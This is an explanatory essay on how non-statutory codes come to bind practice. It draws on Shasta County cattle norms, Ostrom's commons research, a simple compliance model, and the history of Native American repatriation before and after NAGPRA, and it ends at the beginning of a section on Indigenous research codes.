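# When community protocols bind practice before legislation does: museums, Indigenous research codes, open-source licences and frontier AI commitments

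## How can a rule bind people when no statute stands behind it?

A community protocol is a written set of rules that a profession, community or industry adopts without a legislature's authority. Museum associations have written such rules for the return of human remains, Indigenous peoples for the researchers who study them, and programmers for the reuse of their software. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have also published safety promises. Some of these documents changed what people did before any statute required it, and some changed little. Four questions help explain the difference: who wrote the rule, what those enforcing it controlled that others needed, whether anyone could see a breach, and what measurably changed.

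A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A code operates "before legislation" when no statute yet targets the conduct in question, even if other laws apply. Soft law means publicly stated rules that no court or regulator can directly enforce. Most community protocols are soft law, but a software licence is not, because the software's author can sue over it. Usage of the term varies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classes a recommendation as enforceable soft law if the issuing body holds enforcement powers, and only 32 recommendations in its sample met that test. A sanction is a legal, financial or social penalty for breaking a rule. A gatekeeper controls something a rule-breaker needs, such as access to a site, samples, a grant, publication, insurance or copyright permission.

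"Community protocols" also has a narrower meaning in treaty law. Article 12 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2010 *Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* requires governments to consider the customary laws and community protocols of Indigenous and local communities when outsiders seek traditional knowledge about genetic resources. It also requires them to try to support communities in writing such protocols. The duty is soft because it applies "in accordance with domestic law" and "as applicable".

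### Grading a rule

Many rules fall between a statute and a request. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades international agreements on obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties, so that a breach exposes them to legal claims and remedies as well as complaint. Precision is how fully the wording settles what a party must do. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court, arbitrator or agency, to interpret and apply the rule and resolve disputes.

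Each feature is a matter of degree, and a rule can score high on one and low on another. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is binding and precise, but it gave outside bodies little authority to implement it. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord between East and West, is fairly precise but expressly not binding. The American Sherman Act's ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" is vague, but it is hard law because courts have spent more than a century working out what the phrase covers.

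A vague rule does the most damage where no such court exists, because the people it governs interpret it themselves and nobody has the standing to correct a self-serving reading. Frontier AI laboratories are close to this position, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), since they write their own commitments, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the text unilaterally.

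High scores on these features do not guarantee compliance. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers could ask whether more legalized rules produce more of it. They also give an example of a precise rule that achieves less than a vague one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but ignore a limit of 55. More of one feature can also mean less of another. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for tight definitions of each crime to limit the court's discretion. *The Concept of International Delegation* makes the general point that precision can indicate a high level of legalization and a low level of delegation at once.

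A code with no legal force of its own can gain it through contract, property or copyright law. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of Indigenous peoples are internal documents, but they become legally binding once the Bank writes them into a loan agreement. A government that wants the money must accept the terms. A research funder can do the same with a grant contract. An institution that owns a collection can refuse entry to it under ordinary property law. Copyleft, a licence condition that anyone who distributes a program must pass on its source code under the same terms, depends on copyright. Rules that precede legislation therefore usually still rely on existing law. In each of these cases, no statute is aimed at the conduct, but people have reason to comply because a court would uphold a refusal by whoever controls the money, the collection or the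 code.

### Ranchers who ignored the law

Social pressure can also bind people without borrowed law, and sometimes contrary to formal law. The best-known evidence comes from Shasta County, a cattle district in northern California where the legal scholar Robert Ellickson did most of his interviewing in 1982. He reported his findings in *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986) and later included them in his book *Order without Law* (1991).

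He chose the county because its law differed from place to place. Since 1945 the elected county board could "close the range" in particular areas, and it had done so dozens of times. In open range, an owner whose cattle strayed by accident onto unfenced land owed nothing for the damage, but in closed range he owed for all of it, whether or not he had been careless. If the law governed conduct, neighbours in closed range should have settled their disputes differently from neighbours in open range.

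Almost everyone held that an owner is responsible for damage his animals cause, in open range as much as in closed. One rancher insisted on paying for a neighbour's ruined corn because he "felt responsible", and said that the legal status of the land would have made no difference. Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in, so ignorance of the boundaries cannot explain this view. Ellickson thought that figure was unusually high, because a fight over closing one area had ended only months before. The insurance adjusters who settled claims also paid almost no attention to the distinction.

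Enforcement escalated in steps, starting with gossip. If that failed, a victim might herd the stray cattle somewhere very inconvenient for their owner or threaten to shoot them, and a few people did shoot them, although killing livestock was a crime. The next steps were a complaint to county officials, a claim for money without a lawyer, and finally a lawsuit. In most years nobody in the county filed a suit over trespassing livestock. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall a single rancher's claim for trespass damage in twenty years.

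Gossip worked because neighbours depended on each other for much besides cattle, including water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department. They expected to keep doing so for decades, and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. Breaches were also easy to see, because a stray cow stood in the victim's field, usually with its owner's brand on it.

Gossip did not work where those conditions were missing. A large rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis let his herds wander and cared little what the neighbours thought. They complained to the directors of the county cattlemen's association, thinking he would at least care about his standing among other ranchers, but he did not. One neighbour finally sued. Ellis's insurer paid $300 in damages and $100 towards the neighbour's lawyer, and by then the neighbour was leading a campaign to close the range that Ellis used. Ellickson found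 only two trespass disputes in the area that had reached a lawyer, and in both, neither the victim nor the cattle owner had absorbed the local norms.

Shasta County is one rural district and its norms were unwritten, so it offers no direct model for a professional code. The law also had some influence there. Cattlemen feared a closure of the range, mostly because it would hurt them in disputes over collisions with cars, and county officials used that fear. But in both settings, social sanctions work only on people who want something from those who impose them.

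### When compliance pays

A simple condition puts these pieces together. A party complies when

C < p × S + B

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone detects a breach, S is the sanction that follows, and B is any benefit that compliance brings by itself, such as customers' trust. The condition assumes that every detected breach draws the sanction. If rule-keepers often look away, p has to stand for the chance of detection and punishment together.

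A hypothetical laboratory would spend $40,000 a year to follow a code on handling samples. A detected breach would cost it a $200,000 grant, and compliance would earn it goodwill worth $10,000.

| Chance of detection | Expected sanction | Expected sanction plus benefit | Against a cost of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $10,000 | breaks the code |
| 10% | $20,000 | $30,000 | breaks the code |
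| 15% | $30,000 | $40,000 | indifferent |
| 25% | $50,000 | $60,000 | complies |

The break-even chance of detection is (C − B) / S, here 15%. Doubling the sanction to $400,000 halves it to 7.5%. If the chance of detection is zero, no sanction is large enough, so a powerful gatekeeper that cannot detect breaches may change nothing. If B exceeds C, the laboratory follows the code even when nobody is watching, and would probably have behaved that way without a code.

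Irrigators in medieval Castellón, in eastern Spain, seem to have mostly obeyed their water rules even though theft could be profitable. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage a shared resource, such as a pasture, fishery or canal, that each user is tempted to overuse. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) draws on Castellón's surviving books of fines for 1443 and 1486. The fines were "a few pennies at the most", while stolen water could save a crop in a dry spell. Yet Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all. The roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would be little over 3%.

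Such a rule can bind people partly because others detect violations. Guards patrolled the canals and imposed more than one fine a day, and about a third of the farmers encountered a guard in a given year. Farmers brought a third of the cases, and an accuser kept a share of the fine. In rotation systems of this kind, the next farmer in line also tends to be nearby, waiting for his turn. Offenders' reputations also suffered, because everyone heard about the fine.

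Ostrom also explains the benefit term. She borrows the phrase "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who applied it to taxpayers. People choose to comply, but only while they believe that most others do and that cheats are punished, because nobody wants to be the sucker. A small fine that is publicly known reassures the honest majority that someone is watching. Poor detection therefore both tempts people to cheat and removes honest people's reason to stay honest.

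Ostrom found the same pattern in long-lived systems elsewhere and called it graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that start very low and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence, up to banishment. A heavy fine on a usually reliable person in a desperate week causes resentment, and the system may lose a willing member. Her eight "design principles" include graduated sanctions, monitors who answer to the users, a say for users in changing the rules, and governments that do not challenge the users' right to organise. No outside authority did the daily enforcing in any of her cases.

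### Did the code change anything?

Ostrom drew her principles from systems that had lasted for generations, so her evidence cannot show how many communities did the same things and failed. She acknowledged this, calling the principles "quite speculative" and writing that her cases proved such institutions were possible, not that they were likely. Histories of professional codes are even more biased in this way, because people remember the codes that worked and rarely write about those that were drafted and then forgotten.

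In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) coded 77 cases, both successes and failures, from the literature that followed Ostrom's book. Among the cases with usable information, 13 of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions managed their resource successfully, against 4 of the 16 without. Where monitors were users themselves or answered to the users, 27 of 28 communities succeeded, against 2 of the 10 without such monitors. The evidence is therefore decent for graduated sanctions and a good deal better for accountable monitors, but these are still correlations in published case studies, coded by what each study's author reported. Van Klingeren and Buskens removed some of that doubt with a laboratory game in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*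 (2023). They found that graduated sanctions outperformed strict ones in the long term, but found only partial support for the idea that sanctions work better when players choose them.

Comparing conduct before and after a code is adopted gives a misleading measure of its effect if the parties who sign were already changing. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) shows this problem in a treaty commitment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Earlier work by the political scientist Beth Simmons had found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. But Von Stein found that the share of future signatories with restrictions had dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. She compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The two groups differ from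 the start, so a difference in their health is weak evidence of the drug's effect. Once she adjusted statistically for unmeasured differences between countries, the commitment itself seemed to have little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins disputed this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They objected to the statistical assumptions and argued, correctly, that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of one does not count against the other. In the IMF case, the Fund also generally pressed countries to lift restrictions before it urged them to sign. Some of the early drop in restrictions may therefore be an effect of the regime, even though it came before the signature. A fair test of a code has to start measuring several years before adoption and examine what the gatekeeper was demanding during that time.

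Testing whether a code changes practice also requires a comparison group, such as similar museums, firms or laboratories that did not adopt the code over the same years. Even then, an observer can mistake cause for effect. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India in which the forests with hired guards were in worse condition than those without, because villagers were more likely to hire guards where the forest was already in poor condition. Similarly, a profession that adopts a strict code after a scandal may look worse than professions without one.

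The best evidence of whether a rule binds people is often a detected breach and what happened next. A code with no recorded breaches may be perfectly followed or simply unmonitored, and the record alone cannot show which. Castellón's books list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year do not appear a second time.

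## What did museums return before the law required it, and what did the law add?

A few American museums returned Native American remains and sacred objects before federal law required repatriation, the return of human remains or cultural objects to the people they came from. A 1989 statute required it only of the Smithsonian Institution. The Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA) of 1990 covered federal agencies and every other museum or university that receives federal money.

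In 1868 the U.S. Army's Surgeon General ordered field officers to send him Indian skeletons so researchers could test whether smaller skulls made Native people inferior. *U.S. House Report 101-877* (1990), from the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, explained the bill that became NAGPRA. It blamed the 1868 order and a general tolerance of grave-robbing for hundreds of thousands of remains and burial objects that dealers sold or museums kept.

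Tribes that wanted their dead returned were in a weaker position than Ellickson's ranchers. Museums held the remains, and tribes controlled little that curators needed, although they had more leverage over researchers who wanted to work on their land. Tribes often did not know which museum held their dead, so they could not tell when a museum had breached a norm.

### Claims that no federal statute backed

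Maria Pearson, a Yankton Sioux woman married to an Iowa highway engineer, began one of the earliest campaigns. The state's transportation department had uncovered a cemetery containing white burials and one Native person. The state reburied the white dead and sent the Native bones in a box to the state archaeologist's office. This unequal treatment was embarrassing for officials, and no expert was needed to see it. Pearson protested to the governor, and Iowa eventually passed the first state law protecting Native burials. Most accounts date the dispute to 1971 and the law to 1976, although *Service Organizations and the Path to Policy* (Sharamitaro, 2000) quotes one that gives 1976 and 1982. Iowa's law mainly concerned graves in the ground. In 1989 Nebraska went further and required its publicly funded museums to return identifiable remains from their collections, so in a few states a statute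 preceded the federal one.

The Zuni, a Pueblo people in New Mexico, made a more specific demand. Every winter they carve two figures of their twin war gods, the Ahayu:da, and leave them at a mountain shrine to weather away. Anthropologists came across the figures in the nineteenth century, and collectors and museums acquired many of them. Edmund Ladd, a Zuni anthropologist, wrote that religious leaders had come to suspect that the gods' captivity in museums was linked to the world's earthquakes, floods and wars. In 1978 the tribe announced that it wanted the figures back, and it built a stone wall around the main shrine, reinforced with steel bars and barbed wire. Photographs at the National Anthropological Archives show a Zuni delegation meeting the Smithsonian's anthropologists on 26 September that year.

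Persuading museums to return Zuni war gods was slow. The Zuni negotiated with the Denver Art Museum and the Smithsonian between 1978 and 1987, and both eventually gave up their war gods. The Southwest Museum in Los Angeles returned two in April 1990. Its claim to own them was very weak, because the photographer George Wharton James had described in print how he stole them in 1898. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who Owns Indian Artifacts?*, he talked a young Zuni guide into showing him the shrine and carried the figures out at night, wrapped in his coat. In San Diego, tribal officials first contacted museum staff in 1978 and asked them not to exhibit the figure, publish anything about it or let women care for it. The museum returned it only in 1991, after NAGPRA had become law, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Museum Returns Carving of Zuni God to Tribe*. The Art Newspaper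 (2020) reported that more than 100 war gods had been returned since 1978, but that total includes returns from both before and after the statute.

The Zuni had a legal argument as well as a religious one. A war god belongs to the whole community, so no individual could ever have sold one lawfully. Ownership of many other collections was also in doubt. In a 1986 law review article, the Pawnee lawyer Walter Echo-Hawk described how museums had acquired Native objects from individual sellers, from thieves, and from diggers on private and public land, each of which raised different doubts about ownership. In 1989 the New York State Museum returned twelve wampum belts, woven from shell beads, to the Onondaga Nation, which by Sharamitaro's account had first sued for them in 1893.

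In the largest early return on record, Stanford University gave back the remains of more than 1,000 individuals, with their belongings, to the Muwekma Ohlone of the San Francisco Bay area in 1988 and 1989. The university called the return voluntary and gave no reason for it in its response to ProPublica's *Stanford University Heritage Services*, an entry in the news organisation's repatriation database. Stanford may have acted for ethical reasons or because it expected legislation, since Congress was already considering repatriation bills. NAGPRA would probably not have led to this return, because it gives tribal claims only to federally recognised tribes and the Muwekma Ohlone lack that recognition. Stanford later reported 48 sets of remains under NAGPRA, about one for every twenty it had already returned.

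The Smithsonian held far more and returned much less. Its natural history museum had about 4,500 Native skulls, half of which the Army had handed over in 1898 and 1904. In 1984 relatives of Kintpuash, a Modoc leader known as Captain Jack whom the Army hanged in 1873, recovered his skull. They reported that a physical anthropologist there had been using it as an ashtray, according to Suzan Shown Harjo's introduction to the American Indian Ritual Object Repatriation Foundation's *Mending the Circle* (1996). A claim by living relatives for a named man is about the easiest that a museum can face. Thousands of the other dead were unnamed, and the Smithsonian opposed the first federal bill that would have helped tribes to press claims for them. It accepted a general duty to return remains only in 1989, when Congress was writing a statute to set up a new National Museum of the American Indian within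 the institution. The Smithsonian wanted that museum, which gave Congress leverage that no tribe had ever had.

### Codes written with a bill on the table

The Society for American Archaeology (SAA), the main professional body for archaeologists in the United States, adopted its *Statement Concerning the Treatment of Human Remains* in May 1986. The SAA opposed "universal or indiscriminate reburial" and any federal law that set one standard for all remains. It wanted each dispute settled individually by weighing the scientific importance of the remains against the claimants' values and the strength of their tie to the dead. For a known individual with traceable descendants, the SAA held that the closest living relatives should decide.

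That was a real but narrow concession. Few of the dead in museums had names, and scientific importance depended on "professional judgments", so archaeologists assessed one side of the balance themselves. The statement set no penalty and named nobody to hear complaints. Native activists reacted badly. The campaign group American Indians Against Desecration had decided to stay away from that September's World Archaeological Congress in England because talks with American archaeologists were going well. The activist Jan Hammil recalled that the group reconsidered after the SAA adopted the policy.

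Fear of legislation explains much of the timing of the Society for American Archaeology's (SAA) policy. Lovis, Kintigh and colleagues (1999), all members of the SAA's repatriation committee, wrote in *Archaeological Perspectives on the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act* that the society drew up the policy so that it could respond to bills in Congress and state legislatures. One proposal would have made everything later than about 1500 subject to return, even though European contact did not reach the whole country at once.

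Also in 1986, Senator John Melcher of Montana introduced a bill to create a federal commission that would mediate between tribes and museums. The SAA, the Smithsonian and the American Association of Museums (AAM) all opposed it. Sharamitaro found that the museums wanted independent mediation and professional standards rather than a federal regulator. At a Senate hearing in July 1988, Michael Fox, the director of the Heard Museum in Phoenix, testified for the AAM and proposed a year of dialogue. The senators agreed, on the condition that tribes had an equal part in setting the agenda.

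The result was the Panel for a National Dialogue on Museum/Native American Relations (1990). It met four times between April and November 1989, and its members spoke for themselves, not for their organisations. They included Echo-Hawk, Harjo, the head of physical anthropology at the Smithsonian, and several archaeologists and museum directors. The director of the New York State Museum served alongside an Onondaga chief in the year the museum returned the wampum belts.

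The panel agreed on more than its members had expected. Where a tribe had a cultural affiliation with remains, its wishes "must be followed", although two scientists wanted the holding institution to decide after hearing everyone. Members split over remains that nobody could link to a living people. The majority held that present-day Native nations should speak for these dead and that scientists needed their consent to study them. Three members, Lynne Goldstein, Michael Moratto and Douglas Ubelaker, thought that research could take priority there. The same three saw no need for a federal statute, but everyone else wanted one with standards that a court could enforce. The majority wrote that professional standards "alone cannot substitute" for it. The panel noted that, without a statute, some Indian nations had made repeated requests over many years and received no satisfactory answer, or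 no answer at all.

The panel did not end the deadlock by itself. Dan Monroe, then a vice president of the AAM, told Sharamitaro that the breakthrough came over drinks at a conference in New Mexico, where he, Harjo, Echo-Hawk and others sketched a compromise. Two weeks of meetings in Washington followed. Monroe said museums shifted because a growing number of professionals found their old ethical position very questionable, above all on human remains, and because political uncertainty kept growing. He was recalling, ten years later, a decision he was proud of, but his account fits the order of events. The AAM changed its position only after two years in which Congress had made clear that some law was coming.

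### What the two statutes required

The National Museum of the American Indian Act of 1989 required the Smithsonian to inventory its Native remains and the objects buried with them, identify their origins as far as the evidence allowed, notify the tribes concerned and return identifiable remains on request. NAGPRA applied a similar process to other institutions, with deadlines and penalties. *NAGPRA in Fiscal Year 2023* (2024), by the National NAGPRA Program, the National Park Service office that administers the Act for the Secretary of the Interior, lists the claimants as lineal descendants, Indian tribes and Native Hawaiian organisations.

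| Step | What NAGPRA required | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| List | An itemised inventory of remains and associated burial objects within five years; a shorter summary of sacred and communal objects within three | The dialogue panel had urged museums to compile lists on their own initiative |
| Consult | Talks with tribal officials and religious leaders while the inventory was under way | Zuni negotiations; the archaeologists' 1986 code |
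| Notify | Notice to affiliated tribes within six months of the inventory, published in the Federal Register | New as a public duty |
| Return | Prompt return on request to a descendant or affiliated tribe | The 1986 code's test of how strongly claimants were tied to the dead |
| Prove title | For objects, once a claimant raises a sufficient case, the museum must show that it has the right to keep them | Disputes over stolen or communal property |
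| Penalise | Civil penalties for museums; criminal penalties for trafficking | New |

The main test was cultural affiliation, which the Act defined as a "relationship of shared group identity" that can be reasonably traced from a present-day tribe to an identifiable earlier group. A claimant had to show that this relationship was more likely than not. Evidence could come from geography, biology, archaeology, language, folklore and oral tradition. The House committee added that gaps in the record should not defeat a claim alone. The Act also created a category for objects of "cultural patrimony", things so central to a group that no individual could sell them. According to *Repatriation of Ahayu:da* by Ferguson, who had worked with the Zuni on their claims, the war gods became the standard example.

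The Act also protected museums. A museum that returned an item in good faith could not be sued for breach of its duties as a trustee, a risk that museum witnesses had raised at the hearings. Scientists won an exception that delayed return for studies "of major benefit to the United States" until no later than 90 days after the study ended, but the Act left out the SAA's demand that every skeleton be studied first. Museums also wanted a deadline for claims, which would have protected collections, but the SAA opposed it because it believed a claim based on a real relationship should not expire.

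A review committee of seven unpaid members would monitor the work and help settle disputes. Under the first version of the bill, four members would have come from Native nominations. The House committee's version had three from Native nominations, three from museums and scientists, and a seventh agreed on by the other six. The review committee could make findings but could not order a return. According to Native News Online, Rosita Worl, an anthropologist who served on it for 12 years, later told the Senate that tribes spent heavily to bring cases with no guarantee that anyone would act on the findings.

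### Were the early returns too few to matter?

Sceptics can fairly say that the voluntary returns were few and that people who tell the story pick the best ones. Some cases were unusually easy because Kintpuash had living relatives, a thief had boasted in print of taking the war gods in Los Angeles, and the Ohlone lived around the university that held their dead. Refusals and unanswered letters leave less of a record than ceremonies do, and nobody kept a national count before 1990. Ten returns the size of Stanford's would have come to less than 5 per cent of the about 215,000 individuals that museums and agencies eventually listed under NAGPRA.

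Even so, the early returns helped to shape the statute. Museums and tribes had already worked out how to identify, discuss and hand over contested items, so Congress could copy parts of a working process. The drafters also had a clear example in the war gods of property that nobody could sell. The talks won support for the bill as well. The AAM and the SAA, which had helped to stop the Melcher bill in 1988, then helped to negotiate NAGPRA. Harjo recalled that by the end only the Interior Department, which would have to enforce the bill, still opposed it.

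The voluntary returns barely reduced the collections, but they shaped the text of the law, not always in the tribes' favour. In March 1989, before the panel first met, Representative Morris Udall had introduced a tougher bill. It would have given agencies two years to list their holdings and made museums that failed to comply ineligible for federal funds. The negotiated Act replaced the loss of funding with civil penalties, in amounts set by the Interior Department.

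### Thirty years of delay, then a rush

McKeown (2025), who tracks the figures for an association of tribal preservation officers, reports in *Repatriation Update* that by January 2024 museums and agencies had inventoried the remains of 215,426 people, along with 3.9 million objects from their graves. About three decades after the Act, institutions had dealt with only about 40 per cent of the remains. Native News Online reported that the rest would take another 45 years at that pace.

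The affiliation test let museums delay returns. They had to return remains to an affiliated tribe, but they made the first decision about affiliation. If a museum found none, it could list the dead as "culturally unidentifiable" and keep them. The negotiators had deliberately left this category open because they could not agree on it and hoped that experience with easier cases would suggest an answer. Nine years later there were still no regulations for it. Lovis and colleagues argued that the category was scientifically real because some ancient peoples have no traceable successor and older links are harder to show. They also complained that some institutions were returning such remains to groups of unrelated local tribes.

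The dispute was over who should bear the uncertainty about whose ancestors the dead were. The Illinois State Museum kept human remains from a burial mound that a chiropractor had dug up in the 1920s and turned into a roadside attraction. The government had forced the tribes out of Illinois, and the museum maintained that nobody could trace the remains to living people. The Ohio History Connection, which held similar collections, returned the remains of fewer than 20 people in about three decades. In both states, the removal of the tribes made affiliation harder to prove, which helped the museums keep their collections.

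Teeter, Martinez and Lippert, three archaeologists with long experience of repatriation, wrote that some officials went further and focused on how to "minimize or evade" the Act, because they feared losing their best objects, curtailing research and offending donors. Others had lost track of what they held. During a move at the University of California, Los Angeles in 1999, staff found human remains inside an unused air duct. A duty to compile an inventory exposes this kind of neglect in a way that a general promise to respect the dead does not.

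In January 2023 the news organisation ProPublica counted the remains of about 110,000 individuals that institutions had not yet made available to tribes, and published each holder's record. New federal rules, which took effect on 12 January 2024, removed the "culturally unidentifiable" category. The law review note *Repatriation After the 2023 NAGPRA Rule* (2025) describes the other main changes: a duty to care for remains in consultation with tribes, a requirement of consent, and new timelines. Institutions must also defer to Native traditional knowledge, which now carries the same weight as an archaeological report, according to training material from the National Park Service (2025). They have until January 2029 to update their inventories and publish notices for all remains they hold.

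Returns rose sharply, but the timing makes it hard to credit the rule alone. ProPublica (2025) reported that institutions returned a record 18,000 individuals in 2023, before the rule took effect, and 10,300 in 2024. The average over the law's first thirty years was under 3,000 a year. Museums knew in 2023 that the rule was coming, and reporters and senators were asking about their collections. Von Stein's study of treaties was complicated by the same pattern, in which the effect comes before the rule. The Interior Department returned 1,366 individuals in 2024, more than a third of its holdings, after senior officials ordered its agencies in late 2023 to make the work a priority.

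The rule more plausibly explains progress on stalled cases. In February 2024, weeks after it took effect, the Illinois State Museum published a notice making the remains of 1,325 people from a single site available to tribes, though a new state law on reburials had also come into force and the museum's managers said they were already working on the problem. An Ohio museum made the remains of more than 150 people available that year, about 2 per cent of its total. A spokesperson said that tribal partners had asked the museum "not to rush this critical work", so a low number is not always a sign of resistance.

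By late 2025, institutions had repatriated nearly 130,000 of a reported 217,000 individuals, or about 60 per cent. Carla Mattix, a former lawyer for the NAGPRA programme, gave these figures in the Albuquerque Journal's *A turning point for Native American repatriation* (2025). Harvard's Peabody Museum, long one of the largest holders, had repatriated more than half of the ancestors it held by the end of that year and was in active consultation over another 24 per cent, according to its *NAGPRA Data Visualizations*. McKeown (2025) points out that repatriation legally happens when an institution gives up control, so the bones may stay in its building until the tribe chooses a time and place for the transfer. Institutions also report their own holdings, and some have never reported at all.

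The Smithsonian still falls under its own statute and does not appear in the NAGPRA totals. Its natural history museum had returned almost 2,500 sets of remains by the mid-1990s, and by 2024 it had returned or offered 6,989, according to McKeown. In January 2024 a Smithsonian task force recommended that by 2030 the institution return or inter every set of remains it had obtained without consent.

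The 2024 rule could be vulnerable to a legal challenge. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. McKeown considers that decision in some ways the most significant recent event for repatriation. A museum contesting the rule could argue, as Lovis and colleagues did in 1999, that Congress never meant to require the return of remains without an affiliation.

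### Fines that were too small to matter

By the end of September 2024, the Interior Department had resolved 68 allegations that museums had broken the Act and had confirmed 23 of them. Another 73 were pending. Only 12 of the confirmed cases ended in payments, which totaled about $59,000, an average of roughly $4,900. The largest was a $13,500 settlement with the Bishop Museum in Honolulu. Two cases against the University of California, Berkeley ended in settlements with no payment. According to McKeown, the department had not completed an investigation since 2016.

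In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an inventory would cost $50 to $150 for each set of remains. A museum with 1,000 sets would have had to spend $50,000 to $150,000, ten to thirty times the average penalty paid. In the condition C < p × S + B, the sanction S was so small that even a museum certain of being caught could save money by doing nothing. The Act treated each violation as a separate offence, so the department could have imposed much larger penalties, but museums had little reason to expect that it would.

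Yet most of the inventories exist, and ProPublica's database covers more than 600 museums and universities. Fines alone do not explain this. Federal grants lowered the cost, although the roughly $54 million that Congress has allocated since 1994 also had to cover the tribes' expenses. Consultation brought benefits that curators had not expected, so staff who have worked this way for twenty years have their own reasons to comply. Teeter and colleagues describe tribes identifying rare objects, helping to restore them and joining in new research. In one case the Peabody returned a carved crest to a Tlingit clan in Alaska. The Cape Fox Corporation, which had brought the claim for the clan, gave the museum a cedar log in return, and the museum hired a Tlingit carver to make a new pole from it.

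Public listing also made delay easier to see, which seems to have mattered more than fines. Tribes can use the inventories to identify remains taken from their homelands and ask the holders about them. Journalists can rank the holders, and senators can write to those at the top. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was still doing so in June 2026, when he pressed 15 museums and universities to meet their obligations, according to Maui Now's *Schatz presses Museums and Universities to quickly return Native ancestral remains* (2026). This pressure depends on lists that no museum had to publish before 1990, and on people to maintain them. Mattix warned that cuts to grants and Park Service staff threatened the work behind future returns, even though the number of notices in 2025 was similar to 2024.

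### Countries that relied on policy

Canada considered NAGPRA but decided not to copy it. A task force sponsored by the Assembly of First Nations and the Canadian Museums Association reported in 1992. It preferred to settle claims case by case on "moral and ethical criteria", because ideas of ownership differ between cultures, and it left room for legislation later. Returns then depended largely on each museum. The Glenbow Museum in Calgary had already begun lending sacred bundles to Blackfoot ceremonial leaders, but it needed a law to return them fully because the province owned the collection. In 2000 Alberta passed a statute that let the museum transfer ownership of about 250 objects. A national repatriation bill passed the House of Commons in 2019 but died in the Senate. Since no federal statute requires Canadian museums to inventory and report the remains they hold, nobody can calculate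 a national rate of return to compare with the American 60 per cent.

Australia's museum associations adopted a national policy, *Previous Possessions, New Obligations*, in 1993. Under it, museums were to recognise Aboriginal people's primary rights in their heritage and deal with requests for the return of remains. Tasmania had already passed a statute in 1984 to return Aboriginal remains from its state museum, and Victoria had brought skeletal collections under its heritage law. The governments that owned most of the large museums later also paid for returns. Australia is therefore weaker evidence for the power of a voluntary code than it may seem, because the museum associations and the governments that owned the collections were already moving towards returning remains.

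Foreign claims are the clearest test of voluntary rules in American museums, because NAGPRA does not cover them. Stanford has returned remains to communities in Australia and New Zealand, again without a statute requiring it. In 2006 the Association of Art Museum Directors (AAMD) advised members on sacred objects and encouraged them to consider going beyond the law. The advice applied to Indigenous peoples anywhere, whether or not the United States recognised them. Monroe, who had helped to broker the NAGPRA compromise, co-wrote the advice, so the statute had in turn influenced the profession's rules. But foreign claimants get no inventories, deadlines or published notices. A museum can ignore them without leaving a public record, and there is no count of how often that happens.

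British law restricted what national museums could return. The British Museum Act 1963 prevented the trustees of the British Museum and the Natural History Museum from giving away items in their collections except in narrow circumstances, so even a curator who accepted a claim for an ancestor's skull could not return it. Museums not covered by such laws could return items. In 1999, after a vote by the city council, Glasgow's city museum returned a Ghost Dance shirt, believed to have come from the massacre at Wounded Knee, to the Lakota.

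Section 47 of the Human Tissue Act 2004 gave nine national museums the power to transfer human remains that they reasonably believed to be less than 1,000 years old. It did not require them to return anything, set no deadline, penalty or inventory requirement, and left in place the ban on giving up most other objects. Even so, the permission changed practice. British institutions returned almost 500 items between 2010 and 2022, according to the Museums Association's *Almost 500 items repatriated by UK institutions between 2010 and 2022* (2026). The Natural History Museum, which could not lawfully have given up a skeleton before the Act, made the most returns.

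## How do Indigenous communities get researchers to follow their codes?

Indigenous communities can refuse researchers who need fresh blood samples, interviews or clinic records, or admit them only if they first sign an agreement. Tribes seeking the return of remains had little to bargain with, because museums already held them. Research agreements typically settle what participants are consenting to, who keeps the data, and who reads the findings before publication. If a researcher breaks the terms, the community can end the project and may be able to sue for breach of contract, even if no statute covers the conduct.

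American tribes have used this power for decades. Henderson (2018) writes in *Personal Experiences with Tribal IRBs, Hidden Hegemony of Researchers* that tribal councils were the main gatekeepers for research requests by the 1970s. From about 2000, many tribes also set up institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that review studies on people before the research starts. University IRBs mostly ask whether a study could hurt the individuals who take part, but a tribe also has to consider findings that affect all its members, including those who never gave a sample.

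### Codes that began with a health project

In 1995, researchers and the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, near Montreal, wrote a code of research ethics together during the first year of a project to prevent diabetes among the community's schoolchildren. *Participatory Research with Native Community of Kahnawake Creates Innovative Code* (Macaulay, Delormier and colleagues, 1998) describes how they did it. The code made the community a full partner from the design of a study to its publication. Academics led the first drafting, and the community led the revision of 2005 to 2007 (McComber and Macaulay, 2016, *Diabetes Kahnawake experience*). A Community Advisory Board reviews recommendations and makes the final decisions.

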